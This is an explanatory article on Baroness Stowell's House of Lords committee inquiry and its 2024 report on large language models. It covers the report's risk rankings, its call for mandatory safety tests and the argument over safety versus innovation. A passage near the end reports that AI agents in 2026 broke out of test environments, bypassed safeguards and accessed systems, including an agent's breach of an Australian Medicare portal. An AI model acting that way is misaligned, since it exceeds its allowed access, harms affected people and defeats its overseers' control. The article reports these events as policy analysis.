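# Baroness Stowell and the House of Lords report on large language models

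## Baroness Stowell, her committee and the 2023 inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a report on the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and how the UK government should handle it. The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and the committee is a cross-party group of its members that investigates media, digital and creative-industry policy. The Conservative peer Tina Stowell, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, chaired the committee throughout the inquiry. The committee concluded that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety, and that catastrophe from AI was unlikely within three years. It also warned that large AI companies might influence regulation to their own advantage.

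### Stowell's career

Tina Stowell left school at sixteen to become a secretary, according to *The Rt Hon Baroness Stowell of Beeston MBE*, the biography on her own website. She joined the civil service at the Ministry of Defence, spent three years at the British Embassy in Washington, and then worked for five years in the Downing Street press office while John Major was prime minister. Later she ran William Hague's office while he was Conservative leader. She then moved to the BBC, where she was Head of Corporate Affairs from 2008 to 2010, according to the government's biography of her, which has the same title.

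In January 2011 she became a life peer, a member of the Lords whose title does not pass to her children. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists the offices she has held, including government whip, junior minister for communities and, from July 2014 to July 2016, Leader of the House of Lords, the minister who manages the government's business in the chamber.

Her next post was chair of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Matt Hancock, then culture secretary, nominated her in January 2018. The House of Commons committee that scrutinised the appointment questioned her on 20 February and unanimously refused to endorse her. The MPs doubted her neutrality and her experience of the sector, as Mairs reported in *MPs reject DCMS nomination for charity watchdog chief* (2018). Hancock had the final say, and Civil Society's *MPs formally reject Commission chair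 but minister gives backing* (2018) reported that he signalled he would go ahead. Stowell held the post until February 2021.

Parliament's record lists her as non-affiliated from 22 February 2018 to 11 July 2021, which covers her whole time at the regulator. She has since returned to the Conservatives. The official transcript of a February 2026 exchange, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Stowell of Beeston debates involving the Leader of the House*, still has "(Con)" after her name.

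Stowell rejoined the Communications and Digital Committee in July 2021, having sat on it briefly before her Charity Commission job, and became its chair on 19 January 2022. She was still chair when she defended the large language models report in the chamber in November 2024. She left the committee on 30 January 2025, the day the Lords replaced six of its members and appointed Baroness Keeley, a former Labour MP, as chair (Hansard, 2025). In June 2025 she opened a debate on the committee's last report under her, about British AI and creative technology companies that struggle to grow (Hansard, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2025).

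### What a Lords select committee can do

Select committees can advise ministers but cannot make decisions for them. This limited the MPs who opposed Stowell in 2018, and it also applied to her own committee. Most Commons committees shadow a government department, while Lords committees cover broad subjects. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* attributes this to peers' specialist knowledge and the greater amount of time they have. A committee can question witnesses in public, invite written evidence, write to ministers and regulators, and publish a report with recommendations. The House then debates the report, and the government must respond in writing, according to UK Parliament's *Lords select committees*.

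Ministers do not have to accept a committee's recommendations. They have agreed to reply within two months where possible, though the Institute for Government, a think tank, says replies often take longer. It also says that chairs usually want every member to back a report, because a unanimous report is more likely to win cross-party support for its conclusions. Committees rely on that kind of agreement, publicity and persistence for their influence.

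Thirteen peers sat on the committee when it reported, among them the Bishop of Leeds. Several had ties to the media and the arts. Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the appointments and oversight committee of the *Financial Times*, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie sat on the board of the British Library, and Baroness Featherstone had once worked in the creative industries. They declared these interests in the report, and Stowell declared none. The members' interests may be relevant to the committee's views on copyright.

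### The inquiry

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, with a public call for evidence. The committee asked how large language models would develop over the next three years and what the greatest opportunities and risks were. It also asked whether government policy and existing regulators were ready, and how the UK's approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. In the notice announcing the inquiry, UK Parliament's *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), Stowell promised "a sober look at the evidence" and said the scariest predictions about AI must not distract from the most pressing concerns.

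She was blunter in a Lords speech on 24 July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *11 Baroness Stowell of Beeston debates*. She said the committee's task was to "separate hype from reality". She distrusted both the rosy picture painted by technology firms and talk of the imminent collapse of civilisation, and she remarked how "convenient it is to the big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on. Two themes of the eventual report, impatience with talk of doom and suspicion of concentrated corporate power, were therefore in its chair's mind before the committee had heard any witnesses, though that does not make the findings wrong.

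The committee picked large language models as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other media. It left general AI legislation outside its scope and looked only three years ahead, a period that ends in February 2027 if counted from the report's publication.

Between September and November 2023 the committee heard 41 expert witnesses. The first session included Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Later sessions included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, executives from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, officials from four regulators, and publishers and lawyers on copyright. The last session, on 28 November, was with Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI.

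The written evidence came to more than 900 pages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, submitted written evidence but sent no witness, and its rival Anthropic is not listed as a contributor. Organisations that represent or employ writers, musicians, artists, publishers and journalists sent more than twenty submissions.

On 14 September 2023, Stowell also wrote to ten regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the solicitors' regulator. Her letters and the regulators' replies are in the inquiry's list of documents, UK Parliament's *Large language models*. In December, committee members met small businesses at the London offices of the software firm Intuit, then visited Google and University College London.

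Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford, was the inquiry's specialist adviser. He was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which gave evidence to the inquiry. To manage this conflict of interest, he agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry and to stay out of policy work on its core topics while it lasted.

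### Large language models, open and closed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts sequences, above all sequences of words. Developers first gather a very large amount of text, often with web crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit websites and collect their content. During pre-training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. Developers may then fine-tune the model with further training for a more specialised job. The resulting model can write, translate, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code.

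A large language model learns what is plausible, which is not always true. The Communications and Digital Committee said this partly explains "hallucinations", answers that sound right but are inaccurate or invented. It added that even specialists cannot always trace how an input leads to a particular output.

Developers also differ in how much they release. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and offers access, if at all, through a service it controls. The developer of an open model publishes the parameters, and sometimes the code and training data, so that others can run and modify the model. The committee wrote "open access" because people dispute what "open source" means for these models, and it treated openness as a matter of degree. It borrowed a scale from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. DeepMind's Gopher, used only for internal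 research, is at the closed end of the scale, OpenAI's GPT-3, available through a cloud service, is in between, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, is fully open.

The difference matters for policy because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model but has few ways to recall an open one that others have already downloaded. However, closed models give outside businesses and researchers less to examine and build on.

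### The White Paper and the AI Safety Institute

A White Paper is a document in which a British government sets out its policy, often before it legislates. The one on AI, which ministers published on 29 March 2023, left the job to existing regulators. Each was to watch over AI in its own sector with five principles in mind:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
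- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right

The principles were not legally binding, although the government expected to introduce a legal duty to have regard to them later. A central team of officials was to coordinate and support the regulators. Business groups generally liked the flexibility. Critics thought the plan placed too heavy a burden on the regulators and postponed the hard decisions. The committee supported the approach but found that the central team was taking far too long to set up. At the end of November 2023, eight months on, regulators still did not know how it would work.

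The AI Safety Institute grew out of a separate effort, the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose system that developers can adapt to many tasks. Ministers put Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge that June. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI. At the time of the report, it was about three months old, and AI companies cooperated with it voluntarily.

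The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its standing has grown since. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Goldilocks problem

The committee titled its opening chapter "The Goldilocks problem", meaning the difficulty of regulating neither too much nor too little when nobody can see far ahead. With the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, for example, lawmakers intervened too early and too heavily, requiring someone to walk in front of the new steam-driven vehicles waving a red flag. They acted too late on seatbelts, which were invented in 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

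Both mistakes are obvious now because everyone knows how cars turned out, but the examples don't help a minister in 2024 tell which of the two a proposed AI rule resembles. The committee expected the balance to be hard to find, and thought the gap between technology and policy was already acute and would widen. But it also took up Lawrence's point that governments had a rare moment of "steerage" in which their decisions would have effects far into the future. On that view, waiting for certainty also has drawbacks.

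### The recommendations and the three dates

The report ends with 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations. Its executive summary boils them down to ten:

1. Prepare quickly for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Guard against regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they govern, by making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and strengthening governance and transparency in DSIT and the AI Safety Institute.
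3. Treat the arguments for open and closed models with care, and review the security implications quickly.
4. Rebalance government strategy from a narrow view of AI safety towards opportunity.
5. Support computing power, skills and university spin-out companies, and explore a "sovereign" LLM for the UK.
6. Resolve the copyright dispute, with new legislation if need be, and let rightsholders check whether developers have used their work.
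7. Act faster on immediate risks such as cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material, disinformation and discrimination.
8. Find warning signs for catastrophic risks, and make safety tests mandatory for the most powerful models.
9. Give regulators more central support, give some of them powers to investigate and punish, and review who is legally liable for harm.
10. Regulate proportionately, without copying the US, the EU or China, and begin with accredited standards and common auditing methods.

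The committee published the report on 2 February 2024. The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) followed on 2 May, after three months instead of the customary two. Stowell replied to Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at DSIT, the same day, and Donelan answered on 16 May. In July a general election replaced the Conservative government with a Labour one. Stowell continued the correspondence with a letter to DSIT's most senior official at the end of October.

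The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. By then Labour was in government, so a Labour minister had to answer on a subject for which Conservatives had written the official response. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Stowell opened the debate on a motion "to take note" of the report, which the Lords uses when it wants to discuss a subject without making a decision.

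## How the report ranked the risks of AI

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sorted the risks of large language models into near-term, catastrophic and existential. It had found little consistency in how other bodies described AI risk, so it borrowed the impact scale of the National Risk Register, the UK government's list of emergencies that could hit the country, such as pandemics and terrorist attacks.

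| Level | Cost in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The scale measures only how bad an event would be, and the committee described likelihood separately, in words. The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which made it a "limited" event by cost. Existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, is off the scale. The scale has no column for harm to politics or to children, so a disputed election could score low while doing serious damage.

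### Near-term risks

The committee expected the most immediate security risks to be minor to moderate over three years, because it thought LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than create new kinds.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his firm had seen "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the cyber incidents it handled, though it had heard anecdotal reports of fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The firm's own research found that LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. Anley put the added risk at "small to moderate", but pointed out that ransomware had already made the background risk much higher.

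Terrorists could use LLMs to write and translate propaganda or to find instructions for attacks. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the online forum 4chan, users reportedly took two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech. The committee noted that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, or about five a year. At that rate, it would take about eight years to reach 41 deaths, the bottom of the "moderate" band.

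Offenders were already using image generators to make realistic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material, warned that offenders could do this offline, using legal software, with no chance of detection. These images were still a small share of the total, but the committee feared they could overwhelm the police and make real victims harder to find.

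The report cited testimony that disinformation campaigns had become much cheaper. Lyric Jain, who runs Logically, a company that sells counter-disinformation services, said in oral evidence that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent $10 million to $20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election. Jain said experts believed someone could now repeat such a campaign for about $1,000, which would be a 10,000- to 20,000-fold reduction in cost.

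The committee used the lower figure and applied the $1,000 to "comparable disinformation materials", whereas Jain had spoken of whole campaigns. The narrower wording is easier to defend, because an LLM can write posts, but a campaign also needs an audience and accounts that platforms do not shut down. If writing took up a fifth of a $10 million budget, free text would still leave $8 million in other costs. The $1,000 is a plausible price for the text but a poor guide to the cost of the whole campaign, and it does not show whether voters would believe the material.

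Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, was nevertheless "extremely worried" about disinformation and wanted a public awareness campaign. When the committee asked the government about its defences in all four areas, ministers listed existing programmes but would not say whether they were expanding them.

The committee treated bias and discrimination as societal risks and did not include them in its ranking of security risks. Models learn from data that reflects existing inequality, and organisations that use them in recruitment, credit scoring or policing can entrench that inequality. In healthcare, a model that systematically misdiagnosed patients from minority groups could cause casualties.

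### Catastrophic risks

The committee described three plausible ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use a model to help create and release a biological or chemical agent, though this would still take expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. More advanced models might become destructive cyber tools that act with little human direction. Or a model connected to the power grid, the water supply or a military system might suddenly fail. The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", but that nobody could rule them out as models improved and open access models spread.

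This forecast is harder to check because its wording doesn't match the committee's definition of a catastrophe. The committee set the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" £10 billion of damage, so financial damage alone would be enough. But its conclusion is about events that cause thousands of deaths and tens of billions in damage. A cyber attack that caused £15 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet the definition but would not clearly prove the forecast wrong.

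The evidence behind the forecast was also weaker than it looks. In a footnote, the committee cited written submissions from Microsoft, Google and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and DSIT. Three of these came from companies that develop the models, and DSIT wanted to make the UK an "AI superpower". The Royal Academy of Engineering doesn't sell models. Firms may gain by playing down risks or by stressing remote ones, and the committee warned of both. These interests are a reason for caution about the forecast, but they don't make it wrong.

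The same footnote cites two questions from the oral evidence, mainly about human extinction. Neither witness who answered them gave a forecast for catastrophes over three years. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, placed LLMs in the "limited risk" category, but he had just defined limited risk as anything short of extinction. An accident that killed 10,000 people would count as "limited" under that definition, though it would be catastrophic on the committee's scale.

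The committee had stronger evidence that warning signs were lacking. McLean told it that scientists understood the indicators for pandemics, but "we do not have that spelled out" for the most severe AI risks. OpenAI agreed that the science of measuring these risks was at an early stage. John McDermid, professor of safety-critical systems at York, contrasted LLMs with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. In 2014 they found the bug behind a UK air traffic control failure within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think anyone could yet analyse an LLM in that way.

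The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators. The blind spot also weakens the committee's own forecast, because a lack of warnings is reassuring only if people know what a warning would look like. The committee also accepted that models far better than those of 2024 could arrive within the forecast's three years.

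### Existential risk

The committee was most confident in its judgement of existential risks, finding it "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. The basic scenario was that people would build highly intelligent AI into important systems and then lose control of it, either because they gradually handed over decisions or because the AI pursued goals at odds with human welfare. No system capable of this existed, and experts disagreed about whether one ever would.

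In the executive summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The word does not appear in the seven paragraphs on the subject in chapter 5, where the committee described the threat as "highly disputed", gave it a "non-zero likelihood" and said the government had a duty to monitor it. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, repeated the summary's stronger wording, telling its readers that the committee had found apocalyptic concerns to be exaggerated.

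Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the committee one of its main reasons for thinking the danger distant. LLMs could not make and carry out long-term plans, and an AI would seem to need that ability to overcome human resistance. In oral evidence, Russell explained the difficulty using the example of AlphaGo, a program that beats people at the board game Go by looking 60 or more moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors 1,000 commands a second, looking 60 or 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People can plan further ahead because they plan in layers, such as by deciding to attend a meeting before working out which foot to move first.

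Russell did not offer this as a long-term reassurance, because many research groups were working on the problem and making rapid progress. Some of his colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to decide what to do. He was more conservative but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20. The committee quoted the remark about 20 years but not the one about five. Five years from September 2023 is September 2028, well within the decade for which the committee thought existential harm highly unlikely.

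Russell also said that AI systems, which talk to hundreds of millions of people, might slowly make countries more hostile to one another until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. This could happen without any single system planning it. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member of the committee, said the answer had "frightened the life out of me". AI's weak planning was therefore a good argument against one route to disaster in the next few years, but it was a weaker argument for the ten-year forecast and hardly supports the word "exaggerated".

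### Mandatory tests

Although the committee thought catastrophe unlikely, it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk high-impact models, its term for the most powerful ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to give the government early access to their models, but the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on such promises in the long term. Company leaders can change suddenly, as the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023 had shown, and the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. If a company released a dangerous model anyway, it was unclear what ministers could do. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, could only suggest that the developer might have broken some existing rule.

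The committee therefore asked for legal powers to make developers comply with safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down. Developers would have to share their test results with the government. This is a reasonable response to a danger that is unlikely and hard to foresee but would do great harm. Deciding which models to test is the difficult part. The committee considered size, computing power, cost and capability, and thought capability the best guide but the hardest to measure.

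In the November 2024 debate, Stowell asked the minister to promise that tests would apply "only to the largest and riskiest models", arguing that a low threshold would catch too many businesses and curb innovation, according to Hansard. The committee had also warned in its report against creating barriers for smaller developers. But the largest models may not be the riskiest, and a small model trained for a dangerous task could escape testing if the threshold were based on size.

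The Conservative government's response, which Donelan (2024) sent to Stowell, partly met the committee's requests. Officials were building an AI Risk Register that would cover both immediate and catastrophic risks, but the government did not promise to publish it, which the committee had asked it to do. Ministers accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for the most capable systems, but they would not rush to legislate before they understood the risks better. They did not commit to recall powers or to publishing a set of warning indicators.

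Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's work on safety tests in her reply of 2 May. She pressed ministers on copyright, competition and regulatory capture, but did not raise recall powers or warning signs again. Two weeks later, Donelan (2024) wrote that the AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator".

Labour had promised to go further. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, proposed a statutory code requiring AI companies to share test data with the government, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. In the November debate the science minister, Lord Vallance, promised binding requirements for the few companies with the most advanced models and a legal footing for the AI Safety Institute. But on mandatory testing, he called the existing voluntary model "the correct one" (Hansard).

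Such tests are still not law. SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, contained no AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* contrasted the omission with Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that by October ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

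That month the government did propose a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In mid-November, however, the renamed AI Security Institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A day later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in UK policy, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a "power to stop".

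### Objections from peers

AI safety organisations appear to have published little about the report. The most developed criticism of its risk ranking came from peers in the November 2024 debate, whose speeches are in Hansard.

Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but disagreed about what should follow from that. He wanted regulation because AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than anything that existed. If safeguards take years to agree and build, a government has to start before the danger is close.

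The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger criticised the report more harshly. He pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs, and said that a three-year forecast was little comfort to anyone who hoped to live longer than that. He also objected to the committee's "hope" that concern would decline as understanding grew. He compared precautions to fire insurance, which people buy although they don't expect a fire, and argued that humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster. This argument holds even if every probability in the report is right, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on a remote danger when other dangers are already doing harm.

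Griffiths then said he had expressed a "dissentient view" at the start of the inquiry, when the specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, urged members not to dwell on the negatives. Griffiths recalled meeting Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, and wanted to hear similar warnings from people inside AI. Baroness Wheatcroft, another committee member, took the opposite view and warned against a "climate of fear".

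Vallance replied that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He said that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed it, that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was alarmed by it, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was somewhere in between. The minister added that a central government team would monitor the possibility of "autonomous harm". He described the disagreement accurately but did not answer Strasburger's point about insurance.

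### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

By early December 2026, with about two months of the three-year period left, no known AI incident had killed more than 1,000 people in the UK or cost the country tens of billions of pounds. The committee's forecasts about catastrophic and existential risks had both been correct so far.

Three years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one person had put the chance of catastrophe over that period at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. The first would expect a safe outcome 99 times in 100 and the second 80 times in 100, so a safe outcome would surprise neither. Someone who began evenly split between the two estimates should now favour the lower one by only about 55 to 45. Changes in what AI can do are more informative.

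Those changes were large in cyber security. Under catastrophic risk, the committee had discussed tools able to carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously, which it said did not yet exist. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *AI Systems* (2026), one peer said that in September 2025, nineteen months after the report, Anthropic had detected the first documented large-scale cyber espionage campaign to use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The campaign went beyond the small gains in efficiency that Anley had seen in 2023.

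The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that agents also broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards in 2026. One, an OpenAI agent, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident belongs at the bottom of the Lords committee's scale of harm, but it also suggests that the weakness in planning on which Russell had partly relied was disappearing, at least for work on computers.

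The record on terrorism and elections is less clear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention that terrorists have tried to weaponise LLMs, as the committee had expected. The committee's worst case for disinformation was interference that led to a long dispute over the validity of a national election. The UK general election of July 2024 caused no such dispute, but that does not show how many deepfakes circulated or whether they changed any votes.

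Officials and MPs had become more worried by 2026. In January Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had called it reckless to ignore the potential for harm from autonomous systems (House of Lords, 2026). In October the government announced new defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that calls for regulation were growing louder by then.

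The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Its list of gaps began with the need to define the harms from AI and decide which risks are acceptable. The Lords committee had asked for similar groundwork in 2024, when it called for a published risk register and warning indicators.

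## The argument that policy had become too focused on safety

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that during 2023 the government had stopped balancing innovation against risk and begun to concentrate on extreme dangers from the most advanced models. It thought this was harming skills, business adoption of AI and support for disrupted industries. It also argued that a country without strong AI companies and universities would eventually lose its influence over AI safety. For these reasons, it said ministers needed to "rebalance".

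The committee used the phrase "narrow view of AI safety" for a view that neglected both the economic benefits of LLMs and the everyday harms they were already causing. It wanted a more positive account of the opportunities and closer attention to near-term risks, not less safety work overall. It called the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 a significant achievement and accepted that recent advances had required rapid security tests, some of which it wanted to become mandatory.

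### The change of priorities in 2023

The government set up an AI Council in 2019 to give expert advice and promote the growth and use of AI, and published a ten-year National AI Strategy in 2021. The committee wanted ministers to return to the ambitions of that strategy and of the White Paper, and it listed the decisions of 2023 to show how far they had moved from those ambitions.

| Date in 2023 | Decision |
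|---|---|
| 29 March | Ministers announce a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models |
| 24 April | They give it £100 million to speed up that work, secure "sovereign" capabilities and encourage adoption |
| 7 June | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | DSIT puts Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce |
| 7 July | DSIT announces the end of the AI Council |
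| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, with advisers from AI research and national security |
| 9 September | The government disbands the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| 1–2 November | The UK hosts the summit, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The AI Council ended on the day the committee opened its inquiry. The September closure attracted less notice. The committee took its date from a transparency notice that the government had since withdrawn, although a blog post confirmed the closure later that month.

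The taskforce changed most. In April 2023 its job was to help Britain build and use foundation models. In September ministers said its new name reflected its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, its earlier work on British capabilities and the use of AI in public services stayed behind in DSIT.

The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £100 million over its first two financial years, and to spend most of it on safety research. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million. About 87 per cent of that was capital spending, which left less than £5 million for running costs such as salaries.

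McLean told the committee that the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, and said he hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. He said the government had disbanded the two advisory groups because it needed to be more agile, and denied that it had lost interest in responsible innovation.

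Hogarth defended the new priorities. He saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and thought the government should deal with that challenge before turning to the opportunities. If he was right about the urgency, the change was sensible. His answer therefore supports the committee's account of what happened in 2023 but contradicts its view that the change was a mistake.

### Displacement or a change of emphasis

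Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, told the committee that AI safety was important but that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought the broader aims of the National AI Strategy were slipping, particularly on skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors. The Open Data Institute, which promotes the open use of data, complained that the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that large technology companies had done much to shape.

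To show that safety had displaced other work, the committee needed an example of a programme that had lost money, staff or ministers' time to it, and the taskforce comes closest. Ministers had announced £100 million for an organisation that would build capability and encourage adoption, but within seven months it was mainly doing safety research. The committee did not say how much money or how many staff remained with the functions that stayed in DSIT, so it is hard to tell how much they lost.

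Other spending decisions suggest that policy was less focused on safety. In March 2023 the government announced £900 million for a very powerful "exascale" supercomputer and a network of computers for AI research. It added £500 million in November, the same month as the summit. The combined £1.4 billion was 14 times the institute's allocation for its first two years. The committee also noted smaller programmes that supported McLean's view, including university research grants, AI fellowships, a £400,000 competition on fairness and BridgeAI, a scheme to help businesses adopt the technology.

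Donelan used similar figures in the government's formal response. She put total investment in British AI since 2014 at more than £3.5 billion, of which the AI Safety Institute accounted for £100 million, or less than 3 per cent. The comparison favours the government's case because the total covers a decade and the institute was only months old. The total also includes money that ministers had promised but not yet spent. The £1.5 billion she listed for computing included an exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which the Labour government cancelled later that year.

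The response disclosed that public money would pay for fewer doctoral students through the government's AI training centres, though officials hoped private funding would make up the difference. Hall worried about this sort of decline, but the government attributed it to inflation and higher student stipends, and there is no sign that safety spending caused it.

The evidence therefore supports a change of emphasis better than displacement. Ministers changed what they talked about, whom they consulted and the purpose of one organisation. That could still do harm, since ministers have limited time and businesses may treat their speeches as a guide to future policy. The committee's remedy was also partly about emphasis. It told the government to "recalibrate its political rhetoric and attention" and to favour responsible innovation in its funding decisions.

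The technology news site Tech Monitor reported that the committee's intervention had surprised industry observers, because the UK was already known for its hands-off approach to regulating AI. It quoted Carolina Sanchez of the engineering consultancy Cambridge Consultants, who said that putting safety first "does not stifle innovation". She thought clear rules helped innovators, but cumbersome procedures might slow them down.

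The committee mainly complained that the government was paying too little attention to computing power, skills and new companies. A government can do this even when it regulates lightly. The UK's lack of binding safety rules written for LLM developers would therefore have weakened a complaint that such rules were holding companies back, but it did not answer the complaint about neglect.

### Whether influence over safety needs a strong industry

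The committee argued that commercial strength and leadership in AI safety go together. Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, told it that people often acquire the skills most needed for safety by working on commercial models. He warned that if Britain did not help to build or test such models, it would not have the capability to benefit from them. The government would also struggle to recruit specialists if the best had already left for better offers abroad. The Royal Academy of Engineering predicted that a country that fell behind would lose influence over international standards.

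These predictions are reasonable, but the committee did not test them, for example by comparing countries with strong and weak AI industries. Later evidence was mixed. By the government's response in spring 2024, the AI Safety Institute had recruited 30 technical experts, including leading figures from industry and academia. The prime minister called it "a global asset" in his evidence to MPs in November 2026, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute had gained that standing even though American companies made the leading models.

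A small country can therefore gain influence by becoming good at testing other people's systems. But the institute needed to hire people with experience of advanced AI, as Draief's argument would predict. Such people are also easier to recruit in a country with good universities and a large AI laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The committee was writing about long-term leadership, and less than three years is a short time to judge that.

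### How Stowell defended the report

When the committee published the report in February 2024, Stowell said Britain had to address the risks "to be able to take advantage of the opportunities", but that its approach should be "proportionate and practical". She did not want the country to miss "a potential AI gold rush".

She was more dismissive of extreme risks on 22 March, in the Lords debate recorded as *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The bill, from her fellow Conservative Lord Holmes, would have created an AI authority. Stowell opposed the authority and warned against following the EU into overly specific legislation. She blamed a recent focus on "existential sci-fi scenarios" for narrowing the government's view of safety, and asked for better access to computing power and more help for university spin-outs.

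The phrase "sci-fi" went further than the committee's own chapter on risk. Stowell objected to the order of priorities, but she told peers that she did not want to downplay the risks. She mentioned cyber attacks, synthetic child sexual abuse material and discrimination, and supported safety tests for the riskiest models.

By May, Stowell had less to say about the focus on safety, and her criticism was mostly about other subjects. In her reply to Donelan, she was pleased that the government agreed with the committee's "overarching approach" and saw "far-sighted thinking" in several areas. The headline of UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* ended with a call for more action on copyright and market competition.

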